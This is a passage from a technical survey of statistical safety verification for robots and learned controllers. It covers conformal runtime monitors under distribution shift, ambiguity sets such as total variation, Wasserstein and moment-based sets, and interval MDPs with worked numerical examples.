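*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the monitors to groups of robots. It uses STREL, a logic that adds spatial operators to STL. STREL can express, for example, that a drone must always be able to reach another drone below 50 metres within a given communication time, possibly by relaying the message through others.

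They tested a simulated swarm flying between 14 obstacles. The drones had a reference speed of 6 in the sampled distribution and 5.9 in deployment. For an STL requirement on one drone in a swarm of five, the estimated shift was 0.172, so a speed change of less than 2% used up 86% of the allowed failure probability of 0.2. This moved the cutoff from the 401st smallest of 500 calibration errors to the 487th. For the STREL requirement, the estimated shifts were 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145 with five, seven and ten drones, respectively.

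The direct monitor was fast enough to use during flight, taking about 0.09 seconds per run for ten drones, excluding prediction time. Variant I took 7.8 seconds and Variant II took 0.19 seconds. Calibrating the direct monitor took 47 seconds, but the engineer does this before the flight.

Zhao and colleagues also compared three neural networks as predictors, with a target coverage of 70% and ε = 0.217. In one experiment with 100 test runs, the direct monitor covered 78% with a recurrent network, 69% with a convolutional network and 87% with a transformer. With only 100 runs, chance could explain why the 69% fell below the target. But the cutoff had been set to cover about 92% in the simulator, so the drop of 23 points was as large as the whole allowance for the shift. The interpretable monitors covered all 100 runs with every predictor. Coverage is a poor measure of usefulness here, since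 the transformer had the highest coverage of the three direct monitors but the least accurate predictions, which made its bounds too low to be very informative about individual runs.

### A set of reachable states before deployment

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, use the same correction to give a guarantee before deployment, whereas a monitor gives its bound during a run. They train a neural network to predict a whole trajectory from its starting state, and compute a set that contains every trajectory the network can predict from the permitted starts. They then enlarge this set by the robust cutoff for the prediction error. The enlarged set, called a flowpipe, contains a deployed trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ. If every trajectory in the flowpipe satisfies an STL formula,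 the deployed system satisfies it with probability at least 1 − δ.

The tests used an unstable oscillator and a quadcopter with 12 state variables. In both, a simulation with stronger noise represented the real system. The coverage in the table is the share of deployment runs whose prediction error stayed within the cutoff.

| System (noise variance) | Guarantee | Allowed shift | Estimated shift | Robust coverage | Ordinary coverage |
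|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter (×1.8) | 80% | 0.15 | 0.1445 | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter (×2.2) | 70% | 0.25 | 0.2395 | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Oscillator (×1.9) | 77% | 0.225 | 0.2085 | 95.9% | 55.7% |

The ordinary cutoff missed its coverage target in all three experiments, while the robust cutoff exceeded the target. For the oscillator, the ordinary cutoff's coverage fell by 21 percentage points, nearly all of the estimated shift. The robust cutoff was set to cover 99.5% in the simulator, and its coverage fell by less than 4 points. Stronger noise can produce most of the total variation distance at moderate errors, well below a high cutoff. The robust method subtracts the full shift wherever the cutoff lies, so it was more cautious than necessary here.

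The flowpipes partly mask this. Both quadcopter flowpipes contained all 10,000 test trajectories even without the correction, because the computed sets were larger than necessary. For the oscillator, the flowpipe contained 95.9% of trajectories with the correction and 56.5% without it.

Hashemi and colleagues estimated each shift from 300,000 simulated runs. This makes their estimates much more precise than those for the arm, but nobody could collect that many runs on a real quadcopter.

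### When the cause of the shift is known

The correction can be so pessimistic partly because a single number, ε, covers every kind of shift. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticizes the method of Cauchois and colleagues for not distinguishing a shift in the inputs from a shift in how outcomes depend on them. For the arm, the input is the starting position and the outcome is the rest of the run, and only the starting positions changed.

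Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, developed a method for this situation that weights each calibration run by the ratio of its input's probability density in deployment to that in the sampled distribution. The engineer has to know this ratio or estimate it from deployment inputs, without their outcomes. For the arm, the ratio is 1 where the two squares overlap and 0 in the part of the old square no longer in use, so the weighting discards about 146 of the 1,500 calibration runs.

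It does not help with the 9.75% of deployment runs that start outside the old square. If the engineer counts all of these as failures, she needs coverage of 0.8/0.9025 = 88.6% in the overlap, only slightly less than the 89.75% that the total variation bound requires.

For a known change of this kind, rerunning the simulator with the box starting in the new square is simpler. The calibration runs then have the right starting distribution, and the shift is zero if the simulator is otherwise accurate. The robust correction is useful for changes that the engineer cannot reproduce in a simulator, such as unknown friction in the real arm's joints, but she cannot use the simulator to calculate ε for such changes either.

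## Simulated walkers certified for many starting distributions at once

The monitor's bound for the box-carrying arm was meaningful only if the engineer supplied the size of the shift. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this requirement in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*. They first explored a simulated robot's starting states, then looked for a score that the robot would reach under every distribution in a family of starting distributions.

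They tested ten simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in reinforcement learning. The simplest is a pendulum on a cart, with 4 state variables, and the most complex are humanoids with 47. They trained the controllers with DDPG, as Ivanov and colleagues did for half of the F1/10 networks.

A run's score is its average reward per step. The method accepts any other number computed from a trajectory, including an STL robustness value, but the experiments did not use STL robustness. The average covers only the steps up to the end of the episode, so a walker that falls early can score as well as one that stays upright.

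### Networks that bracket the score

An "imprecise neural network" is a small group of networks, three in these experiments, that each predict the score from the starting state. Their highest and lowest predictions are the upper and lower estimates of the score. Training penalizes the squared distance by which a score falls outside this range, plus a constant β times the range's width.

Near starting states that occur often in the training data, the three predictions are usually close together. Elsewhere they tend to differ, because the networks began with different random weights. Dutta and colleagues use the width of the bracket to decide where to simulate next:

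1. They draw 200 starting states from the whole permitted set, simulate a run from each, and train the networks.
2. Sherlock, a verification tool for neural networks, searches for the starting state with the widest bracket.
3. They simulate 200 more runs from a small box around that state and retrain the networks.
4. After 20 rounds of steps 2 and 3, or 4,200 runs in total, Sherlock finds the minimum of the lower estimate over the explored region. Subtracting a margin λβ from this minimum gives the certified score.

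Because the networks are piecewise linear, Sherlock can solve each search as a mixed-integer linear program. Finding the widest bracket took about 1.3 seconds on average for the pendulum and 127 seconds for the four-legged "Ant" on a 96-core machine. Sherlock searches the three small networks exhaustively but does not analyse the controller or the simulator, so the link between predicted and simulated scores is still statistical.

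### What the margin guarantees

The theorem guarantees that a run's score stays within λβ of the bracket with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, where λ is a constant. Dutta and colleagues use λ = 20, which gives 95% confidence.

The proof assumes that training has reached its optimum. Lowering the lower estimate slightly, by h, increases the width penalty by βh and reduces the squared penalty by 2h times the average shortfall, which is the average amount by which scores fall below the estimate. At the optimum these two changes cancel, so the average shortfall is β/2. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a shortfall of λβ or more is at most (β/2)/(λβ) = 1/(2λ). The same bound holds above the bracket, so a score misses the bracket by λβ or more with probability at most 1/λ. A safety engineer cares only about low scores, and with λ = 20, a score falls less than 20β below the lower estimate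 with probability at least 97.5%.

The family of starting distributions consists of all mixtures

(1 − α)P + αQ.

An α-contaminated family consists of starting distributions of the form (1 − α)P + αQ, where P is a weighted mixture of uniform distributions over the explored regions and Q is any distribution. The engineer chooses α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.05, up to 5% of robots may start in the worst possible states.

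If the networks could fit any function and training were perfect, the balance would hold at each starting state separately, and the guarantee would cover every distribution of starting states. Real networks trained on 4,200 runs may fit badly at some starting states, and Q's whole share can fall on those states. A much simpler bound still holds in this case and needs no networks. If a fraction p of runs succeeds under P, at least a fraction (1 − α)p succeeds under every member of the family. With α = 0.05, a success rate of 99.7% under P would therefore mean at least 94.7% under every member.

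### Results for the ten bodies

To check the certified scores, Dutta and colleagues simulated 20,000 runs for each body, with starting states drawn uniformly from the whole permitted set. They also compared the width of the bracket, including the margins, with the width of the intervals from ordinary conformal prediction. The results below are for β = 0.001.

| Body (state variables) | Certified score | Runs above it | Conformal: coverage, width | Imprecise networks: coverage, width |
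|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (29) | −1.58 | 100% | 94%, 3.2 | 100%, 4.3 |
| Half-Cheetah (18) | 9.1 | 99.8% | 93%, 0.49 | 100%, 1.9 |
| Hopper (12) | 1.45 | 99.8% | 97%, 2.9 | 100%, 2.5 |
| Humanoid (47) | 4.5 | 100% | 98%, 2.7 | 99%, 2.8 |
| Humanoid-Standup (47) | 100 | 100% | 95%, 143 | 99%, 305 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum (6) | 9.1 | 100% | 94%, 0.0067 | 100%, 0.051 |
| Inverted Pendulum (4) | 0.98 | 100% | 100%, 0.0012 | 100%, 0.042 |
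| Reacher (8) | −0.1 | 100% | 91%, 0.033 | 100%, 0.085 |
| Swimmer (10) | 0.12 | 100% | 92%, 0.0028 | 100%, 0.05 |
| Walker2d (18) | 0.35 | 99.7% | 94%, 5.2 | 99%, 5.2 |

The imprecise networks exceed the 95% target in every case, but their intervals are sometimes much wider. For the Inverted Pendulum, the interval is 35 times as wide as the conformal one, and the two margins of 0.02 account for almost all of that width.

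Dutta and colleagues present the uniform runs as a distribution shift for conformal prediction, because its calibration runs came from the mixture of explored regions. But ordinary conformal prediction's average coverage across the ten bodies was almost the same without the shift (94.7%) as with it (94.8%), so the experiment provides little evidence about robustness. The robust correction of Cauchois and colleagues, with a shift allowance of 0.02, also reached 95% coverage for every body, and its intervals were narrower than the imprecise networks' for seven of the ten.

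It is also unclear whether the family includes the uniform distribution, as Dutta and colleagues say it does. It does if the engineer may put all of P's weight on the whole permitted set. But only 200 of the 4,200 runs were drawn from the whole set, and the rest came from small boxes. A box half as wide as the permitted set in each of 47 coordinates fills 1/2⁴⁷ of the set's volume, so P is trillions of times denser inside the box than the uniform distribution. If the weights are proportional to the number of runs, the family includes the uniform distribution only when α is almost exactly 1, and a family with α = 1 contains every distribution.

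For the uniform distribution alone, far fewer runs are enough: with 59 fresh runs, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of new runs will score no lower than the lowest of the 59. In slides for their conference talk, Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2025) list as limitations that the method is conservative, that its distribution set has a particular shape and that it has many parameters to tune. One of these parameters is β. For the Half-Cheetah, three values of β gave certified scores of 3.97, 9.1 and 8.71, and the margins explain only 0.2 of the difference.

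### Charging for distance

The contaminated family is one kind of ambiguity set. In the theory of imprecise probability, an event's "lower probability" is the smallest probability that any member of such a set gives it (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025, *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*). A certificate for an ambiguity set is a lower bound on the lower probability of satisfaction.

The shape of the set of distributions determines how an adversary may alter the simulated runs. A total variation ball of radius 0.005 lets her move 0.5% of the runs anywhere, while a Wasserstein ball lets her move any number of runs but limits the average distance moved, taken over all runs. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance between paired samples, over all couplings. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein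 Balls*, describe the ball's radius as a transport budget.

We can measure the distance between two robot trajectories as the largest gap between their positions at any step. For the toy robot, a run's distance from the nearest violating trajectory is then at least the run's robustness value.

Suppose that an engineer has 1,000 simulated runs, none of which failed, at distances of 0.001, 0.002, … 1.000 metres from violation. The radius is 0.005 metres, so the adversary has a total of 5 metres to spend. Her best plan is to move the nearest runs first. Moving the first 99 costs

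0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + 99) = 4.95 metres.

The next run is 0.100 metres from violation and she has 0.05 left, so she can move half its probability. In the worst case, 99.5 runs out of 1,000 fail, or 9.95%.

The theorem that Chen and colleagues use shows that no other plan does better. The same number comes from a dual formula, which replaces the search over distributions by a search for one number κ, a price per metre:

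worst failure rate = min over κ ≥ 0 of { κθ + (1/N) Σ max(0, 1 − κdᵢ) },

where θ is the radius, N the number of runs and dᵢ the distance of run i from violation. The adversary gains 1 for a failure and pays κdᵢ for it, so she moves only the runs for which κdᵢ is below 1. The minimum is at κ = 10, where the first term is 0.05 and the second 0.0495. Every other price also gives a valid upper bound, only a looser one. For example, κ = 5 and κ = 20 both give 12.45%.

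Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved a general version that covers random processes over time and cost functions other than distance. Evaluating it requires only the baseline model, here the simulator. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) allows several cost functions, each with its own budget, so an engineer might set one budget for errors in position and another for errors in speed.

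A Wasserstein ball suits small, frequent errors, and a total variation ball suits rare, large ones. The following table applies both balls to the 1,000 runs for each of the toy robot's two kinds of mismatch, assuming that a failed brake displaces the robot by 2 metres.

| Mismatch | Total variation radius | Worst-case failures | Wasserstein radius | Worst-case failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 200 steps is 1 mm too long | 1 | 100% | 0.2 m | 63% |
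| The brake fails in 18.1% of runs | 0.181 | 18.1% | 0.362 m | 85% |

For the long steps, even 63% is too pessimistic. The radius limits only the average displacement, so the adversary may leave some runs unchanged and move others by more than 20 centimetres. If an engineer knows that no run moves by more than 20 centimetres, they can tighten the property by that amount, as in a simulation relation, and show that at most 20% of the runs fail.

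Chen and colleagues point out that a Kullback-Leibler ball around the 1,000 runs contains only reweighted versions of those runs. None of the runs failed, so the worst-case failure rate within the ball is 0% at any radius.

### Fixing the mean and covariance

An ambiguity set can contain every distribution with a given mean and covariance, rather than only those near the simulated distribution. For the 1,000 runs, the distances from violation have a mean μ of 0.5005 and a variance σ² of 0.0833. By Cantelli's inequality, the worst-case failure rate is σ²/(σ² + μ²), or about 25%. In that worst case, a quarter of the runs are exactly at the edge of violation and the rest are 0.67 metres from it. Chen and colleagues note that a set of this kind does not shrink to a single distribution as the data accumulate, so more simulated runs do not help.

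*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) uses such sets to verify neural networks. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level ε is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of cases. If it is at most zero for every distribution in the set, a positive loss has probability at most ε under each of them. The condition also limits the size of positive losses, since a few very large ones would raise the average above zero. Kishida describes the input, the network's activation functions and the safety requirement by quadratic inequalities. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization, then checks whether the first two imply the third.

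Her first example is a small network controlling a system with two state variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1/4. At ε = 0.1, the input region is a disk of radius √5 ≈ 2.24. For a normal distribution with the same variances, a disk of radius 1.07 would contain 90% of states. The larger disk allows for a distribution that puts a tenth of its probability at radius 2.24 and the rest at the origin. Kishida proves that an older method based on Chebyshev's inequality gives the same region for this example. The newer method also handles other shapes, such as polytopes.

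Her second example is a classifier of handwritten digits. She generated inputs from six types of distribution, intended to share the mean and covariance of the images of a "6", and used ε = 0.2. The margin is the network's score for "6" minus its highest score for any other digit.

| Distribution | Correctly classified | Average margin in the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 6.45 |
| Normal | 100% | 4.28 |
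| Lognormal | 98.6% | 3.87 |
| Weibull | 98.5% | 3.83 |
| Power law | 97.3% | 3.94 |
| Student's t | 94.3% | −0.09 |

Kishida interprets the last row as a failure in the tail of a heavy-tailed distribution. But the certificate was meant to cover every distribution with this mean and covariance, so either the samples did not reproduce these moments or the condition she checked does not guarantee a positive average margin.

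An engineer may also know roughly how each starting coordinate varies but not how the coordinates depend on one another. In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) compute bounds on a network's output that hold for every distribution consistent with this partial knowledge.

### Choosing the radius

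The main objection to all these guarantees is that the engineer chooses the set. The 1,000 simulated runs do not show that the real robot lies within 0.005 metres of them, and a smaller radius always gives a better-looking certificate. The contaminated family has the same weakness because α also limits the shift, although Dutta and colleagues claim the advantage of not needing to know the shift's size in advance. They do not list α among their experimental settings.

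The engineer could estimate the radius from data. Chen and colleagues note that a properly calibrated Wasserstein ball is a confidence region for the distribution that generated the samples, so she needs real runs for the ball to include the real robot. Blanchet and Murthy observe that any coupling gives a valid upper bound on the transport cost, so she could start the robot and the simulator from the same states and average the distances between their trajectories. She must allow for sampling error in this average, which is hard if large displacements are rare. A fault that throws the robot 2 metres off course in one run out of a hundred adds 0.02 metres to the true average, four times the radius in the example, even if it occurs in none of her real runs.

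The engineer can also leave the radius open and report the largest one at which the property still holds. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) gives the condition for N runs and a tolerated failure rate ε. The property holds for the whole ball exactly when the sum of the distances to violation for the εN nearest runs, divided by N, exceeds the radius. At a tolerated rate of 5%, the distances for the 50 nearest runs add up to 1.275 metres, so the radius must stay below 1.275 millimetres. At 1%, the limit is 0.055 millimetres.

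Computing these limits requires no assumption about the real robot, and they allow policies to be compared fairly. A policy whose runs all stay 0.3 metres from violation would tolerate 15 millimetres at the 5% level, about twelve times as much, although neither policy failed in simulation. Someone still has to judge whether the real robot is within the limit. If its steps are a millimetre too long, the average displacement can reach 200 millimetres, and neither certificate applies. The calculation also treats the 1,000 runs as the simulator's exact distribution, so part of the radius has to cover sampling error.

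The distribution at the centre of the set is also a choice. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, advises readers to check whether the sampled distribution arises naturally from the problem or was constructed, for example by sampling uniformly. The uniform distribution of the MuJoCo bodies' starting states is constructed, whereas a walker in use would start wherever its last movement left it.

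### Starting states and dynamics

Robustness to different starting states in a simulator does not ensure robustness to errors in the simulator's dynamics. Dutta and colleagues did not change the simulator or the controller in any of their tests. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, a walker may fall from a starting state that was safe in simulation, even if the distribution of starting states is unchanged. The tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) cites several studies in which small uncertainties absent during training substantially degraded learned controllers.

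The theorem of Dutta and colleagues is also stated for a set of distributions for the score given the starting state, which could represent different floors. But their algorithm does not construct such a set, and the proof does not hold for one in general. The proof requires the average shortfall to be at most β/2 under every distribution in the set, but training balances the penalties only under the distribution with the largest total loss.

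A small example with a single starting state, β = 1 and λ = 20 shows the problem. On floor A, every run scores 0 except one in 10,000, which scores −5,010. On floor B, every run scores −40. A lower estimate of −10 minimizes the loss, and the average squared shortfall is then 2,500 on floor A and 900 on floor B. Subtracting the margin of 20 gives a certified score of −30, which at least 95% of runs should reach on either floor, but no runs reach it on floor B. The squared shortfalls support a weaker guarantee. Since their average is at most 2,500 on both floors, at most 5% of runs can score more than 224 below the lower estimate.

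An engineer can cover some errors in the dynamics by treating uncertain parameters, such as friction or braking power, as extra starting coordinates and sampling them. The family then includes different distributions of friction, but it still leaves out events missing from the simulator, such as the reflected laser rays in the F1/10 corridor. A Wasserstein ball over whole trajectories can include such events if its radius is large enough.

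## Learning intervals for unknown transition probabilities

Dutta and colleagues varied a walker's starting state but took the simulator's dynamics as given. An engineer who doubts the dynamics can count the outcomes observed in each state and use the counts to build an interval MDP, which has a range for each transition probability. If every range contains the true probability, the policy's worst result in the interval MDP is a lower bound on its result in the system that produced the counts. The amount of data determines the width of the ranges, so the engineer doesn't have to guess a radius.

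### From counts to intervals

Suppose the toy robot drives around while the engineer records each transition as a state, an action and a next state. If the robot chose an action n times in some state and reached a particular next state k times, the estimated probability is k/n. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability is within

c = √( ln(2/γ) / (2n) )

of this estimate, except with probability γ. For 1,000 visits and γ = 0.01, c is 0.051. An action that the robot never tried in a state gets intervals from 0 to 1.

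All the intervals have to be correct at once, so the usual method divides a total error allowance equally among the unknown transitions. This raises c only modestly because γ appears inside a logarithm. If a model has 86,912 transitions and a total allowance of 1%, each transition gets an allowance of about one in ten million, and c rises from 0.051 to 0.091. The bigger difficulty is that the robot has to try each action in each state 1,000 times.

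The number of visits also must not depend on the outcomes. A robot that repeats an action until it succeeds always ends its record with a success, which biases the estimate. The engineer can avoid this by using only the first 1,000 visits to each state, or a confidence sequence, a bound that holds for all sample sizes at once.

### The adversary's step

To find the policy's worst-case satisfaction probability, we imagine an adversary who picks the transition probabilities from the intervals. Let V_k(s) be the lowest satisfaction probability she can force from state s with k steps left, where the state also records whether the robot has already reached the goal. V is 0 once the robot enters the forbidden zone. With no steps left, it is 1 if the robot has reached the goal without entering the zone and 0 otherwise. For earlier steps,

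V_{k+1}(s) = min over p of Σ p(s′) V_k(s′),

where the minimum covers all probability distributions p that respect the intervals for the policy's action. This calculation is called robust value iteration. An engineer who wants the best policy, and not a bound for a given one, also takes the maximum over actions at each step.

The adversary finds her minimum as follows:

1. She sorts the possible next states by V_k, lowest first.
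2. She gives each next state the lower end of its interval.
3. She distributes the remaining probability in the sorted order, raising each state to the upper end of its interval before going on to the next, until the total is 1.

No other choice is worse for the robot, because moving probability to a state with a higher value can only help it. In the following example, the robot has tried to go straight ahead 1,000 times from a position near the forbidden zone, and each interval has an error rate of 0.01.

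| Next position | Estimate | Interval | V_k | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, beside the zone | 0.085 | 0.034 to 0.136 | 0.60 | 0.136 |
| Left | 0.085 | 0.034 to 0.136 | 0.95 | 0.085 |
| Straight ahead | 0.830 | 0.779 to 0.881 | 0.98 | 0.779 |

The lower ends add up to 0.847, which leaves 0.153 of the probability to assign. The adversary uses 0.102 of this to raise the first position's probability to its upper end and adds the remaining 0.051 to the second's. The robot's value is then 0.926, compared with 0.945 with the estimated probabilities.

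*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) uses a simpler step that ignores the upper ends of the intervals. Each next state gets the probability at the lower end of its interval, and the worst next state also gets all the remaining probability, which would give 0.908 here. If the engineer doesn't know all the possible next states, the remaining probability has to count as failure, and the value falls to 0.816. Only this last version allows for an event that is missing from the data, such as a brake failure.

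Ashok and colleagues ran both versions for 30 minutes on 16 benchmark problems. When they gave the algorithm the number of possible next states for each action, the upper and lower bounds on the satisfaction probability were less than 0.1 apart in all 16. Without this information, the bounds were that close in only six problems, and in five others they revealed nothing about the probability.

A property without a deadline, such as "eventually reach the goal", raises a further difficulty, because a run that keeps revisiting the same states might still leave them. Ashok and colleagues therefore require a known minimum for the transition probabilities. If an exit has a probability of at least 0.01 on each visit, there is less than a 1% chance that 459 visits will miss it. But the minimum is an assumption about the system. If the exit is a brake failure with probability 0.001, there is a 63%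 chance that 459 visits will miss it.

### Ten steps across a bridge

Small uncertainties in the transition probabilities add up over a run. Suppose a robot must cross a bridge of ten squares and falls if any step goes wrong. It has visited each square 1,000 times and moved on safely 990 times. The estimated probability of crossing is 0.99^10 = 0.904. With Hoeffding intervals at an error rate of 0.01, the adversary can reduce the success probability of each step to 0.939, which lowers the probability of crossing to 0.939^10 = 0.53. The ten error rates add up to 10%, so this bound holds with only 90% confidence. For 99% confidence, each interval needs an error rate of 0.001, and the bound falls to 0.48.

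Direct testing would give a much better bound from the same data. About 1,100 attempts to cross the bridge would produce these counts, and about 995 would succeed, which gives a Clopper-Pearson lower bound of 0.88 at 99% confidence. The interval MDP gives a lower value because its adversary sets all ten estimated probabilities to the bottom of their intervals, whereas random errors partly cancel out. As with a learned simulation relation, learning the intervals is worthwhile when the engineer reuses the data for other policies.

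*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) gives a physical example of the same problem. Wind may push a drone into an obstacle on its left or on its right, but is unlikely to do both. The adversary in an interval MDP, however, can choose the worst wind separately at each position.

The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of transition probabilities "rectangular" if the choice for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for another. Rectangularity makes the bound pessimistic, but it also allows the worst case to be computed separately for each step. Without it, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large models.

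### A drone in changing weather

Combining counts from different environments in one interval MDP can produce a false guarantee. Suppose a robot makes one attempt at each of 1,000 doors and opens 500. With a Hoeffding interval around 0.5, the worst-case probability that at least one of ten attempts at a new door succeeds is 0.997. But if half of the doors are locked and the others always open, the true probability is 0.5. The Markov property fails because the outcome of every attempt at a door depends on whether it is locked, which is hidden.

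Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, learn a separate interval MDP for each sampled environment. They assume that each environment has fixed parameters, such as the strength and direction of the wind on one day, drawn from an unknown distribution. Their certificate consists of a satisfaction probability and a risk, which is the probability that the policy achieves a lower satisfaction probability in a new environment. Rickard and colleagues had already given such guarantees, but their method needs the exact transition probabilities of every sampled environment.

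In the drone benchmark, the drone has to reach a target zone without hitting an obstacle. The model has 4,096 states and 15 parameters, each of which affects how likely the drone is to drift at one x-coordinate. Schnitzer and colleagues sampled 600 environments and used half for training. For each transition, they merged the intervals from these 300 environments into one that covered them all, then computed the best policy against an adversary. They then learned an interval MDP for each of the other 300 environments and calculated the policy's worst-case satisfaction probability in each. They certified the lowest of these 300 values.

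| Drone benchmark | |
|---|---|
| Environments for training and for verification | 300 and 300 |
| Trajectories per environment | 1,000,000 |
| Confidence in each interval MDP | 99.99% |
| Lowest true satisfaction probability in the sampled environments | 0.711 |
| Certified satisfaction probability | 0.710 |
| Bound on the risk, at 99% confidence | 0.027 |
| Share of 1,000 new environments below 0.710 | 0.003 |

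If the 300 satisfaction probabilities were known exactly, the risk bound would follow from the largest-of-N argument that Akella and colleagues used for the sim2real gap. With 99% confidence, a new environment's satisfaction probability would fall below the lowest of the 300 with probability at most 0.015. But each of the 300 lower bounds may be wrong with probability 0.0001, so there is a 3% chance that at least one is wrong, which exceeds the 1% allowed in total.

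Schnitzer and colleagues solve this by allowing for m wrong bounds. Suppose that at most one is wrong. Then at least one of the two environments with the lowest true values has a correct bound, so the certified value cannot exceed the second-lowest true value. In general, it cannot exceed the (m + 1)-th lowest. For N environments and a total error allowance η, the risk bound ε solves

P(at most m bounds are wrong) − (1 − η) = Σ from i = 0 to m of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i),

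where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i environments out of N. The right-hand side is the probability that at most m of the N environments fall in the worst fraction ε.

Any m gives a valid bound. For the drone, m = 1 gives 0.022 and m = 2 gives 0.028, so the published 0.027 could be slightly lower. But Schnitzer and colleagues reported the best of several policies. If they used the verification environments to choose among five candidates, dividing the 1% by five would raise the bound for m = 1 to about 0.029.

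The observed risk of 0.003 is expected, since a new value is lower than all of 300 earlier ones with probability 1/301. The engineer can also discard the worst few environments to certify a higher satisfaction probability at a higher risk. Discarding five raises the risk bound to 0.052 (the observed risk was 0.023), and discarding ten raises it to 0.075 (the observed risk was 0.057).

A policy can have a certificate and still perform badly. For a vehicle that must keep in contact with its controller, a policy trained with a different method had a certified satisfaction probability of 0.0002, and the true value was just as low.

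### What 0.710 and 0.027 mean for a flight

Together, the two numbers imply that a flight in a new environment succeeds with probability at least 0.973 × 0.710 = 0.69. An engineer who needs only this overall probability could fly the drone once in each of 300 new environments, which takes 300 flights instead of 300 million. If 240 flights succeeded, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound would be 0.74 at 99% confidence. But these flights would not show whether the drone fails on about one flight in five every day or on every flight one day in five. The certificate from the interval MDPs excludes the second case, since at most 2.7% of days can have a satisfaction probability below 0.710.

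Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that one could sample an environment by taking the drone outside on a new day. But a million one-minute flights would take almost two years, and the wind would have to stay the same throughout. The days would also have to be independent draws from the distribution of days on which the drone will later fly. Three hundred consecutive days are not independent, because weather often carries over from one day to the next, and 300 summer days provide no guarantee for winter.

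### Binomial intervals and pooled counts

The Clopper-Pearson method gives a better bound for the bridge than Hoeffding's inequality, as it did for the toy robot's clean runs. For 990 successes in 1,000 visits and an error rate of 0.01, its interval starts at 0.979, compared with 0.939 for Hoeffding's inequality. This raises the worst-case probability of crossing from 0.53 to 0.81. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 21,000 visits per square to match this.

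If the ten squares have the same surface, the engineer can also pool their counts. She then has 10,000 visits with 9,900 successes and needs only one interval, to which she can assign the whole error allowance. The table below shows the worst-case probability of crossing the bridge at an overall confidence of 99%.

| | Separate counts | Pooled counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.78 | 0.88 |

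The last value equals the bound from direct testing. Pooling also helps explain why the drone's certified value was within 0.001 of the true one, since Schnitzer and colleagues pooled the counts of transitions with the same probability. However, pooling is safe only if the probabilities are equal. If nine squares never fail and the tenth fails once in ten attempts, the pooled counts look the same as if all ten were equally likely to fail, but a policy that crosses the tenth square ten times succeeds with probability 0.35.

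Meggendorfer and colleagues found that, on standard benchmarks, binomial intervals needed between 1.2 and 1.44 times fewer samples than Hoeffding intervals to learn every transition probability to a given precision. The gain is smaller than for the bridge because they planned for the worst case, in which a transition occurs half the time.

They gained more by examining the model's structure. If an action has only two possible next states, one interval is enough for both. States from which the robot is certain to reach the goal, or certain not to, need no intervals, which leaves a larger error allowance for the rest. All the improvements together matched the older method's precision with 2 to 134 times fewer samples. The largest reduction, from 61,140 samples to 455, was for a network protocol with a deadline.

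Schnitzer's and Meggendorfer's groups also both use another binomial method, the Wilson interval with a continuity correction. For rare transitions, this interval can miss the true probability more often than its confidence level allows, although Meggendorfer and colleagues state that it keeps its confidence for every true probability. Suppose a transition has probability 0.00003 and the robot visits the state 1,000 times. In about 3% of such experiments, the transition occurs at least once, and the 99% Wilson interval then starts at 0.000033 or higher, which excludes the true value. The error rate is therefore about 3% instead of 1%. The discrepancy is much larger when the total allowed error is divided among thousands of transitions, because each transition is then allowed only a tiny error rate. This undercoverage matters if the robot needs a rare event to succeed. For rare failures, the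 relevant bound is the upper end of the interval, which is cautious. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the problem.

### Parameters shared by different transitions

Transitions can depend on the same parameters without having equal probabilities. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, its chance of successful communication is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the weights v₁ and v₂ are known and the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are not. A parametric MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities are formulas of this kind.

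They first compute an interval for each distinct formula from the pooled counts. An interval from l to u gives the constraint

l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u.

Together, the constraints define a region of possible parameter values. If every interval is correct, this region contains the true values, so it has the same confidence as the intervals.

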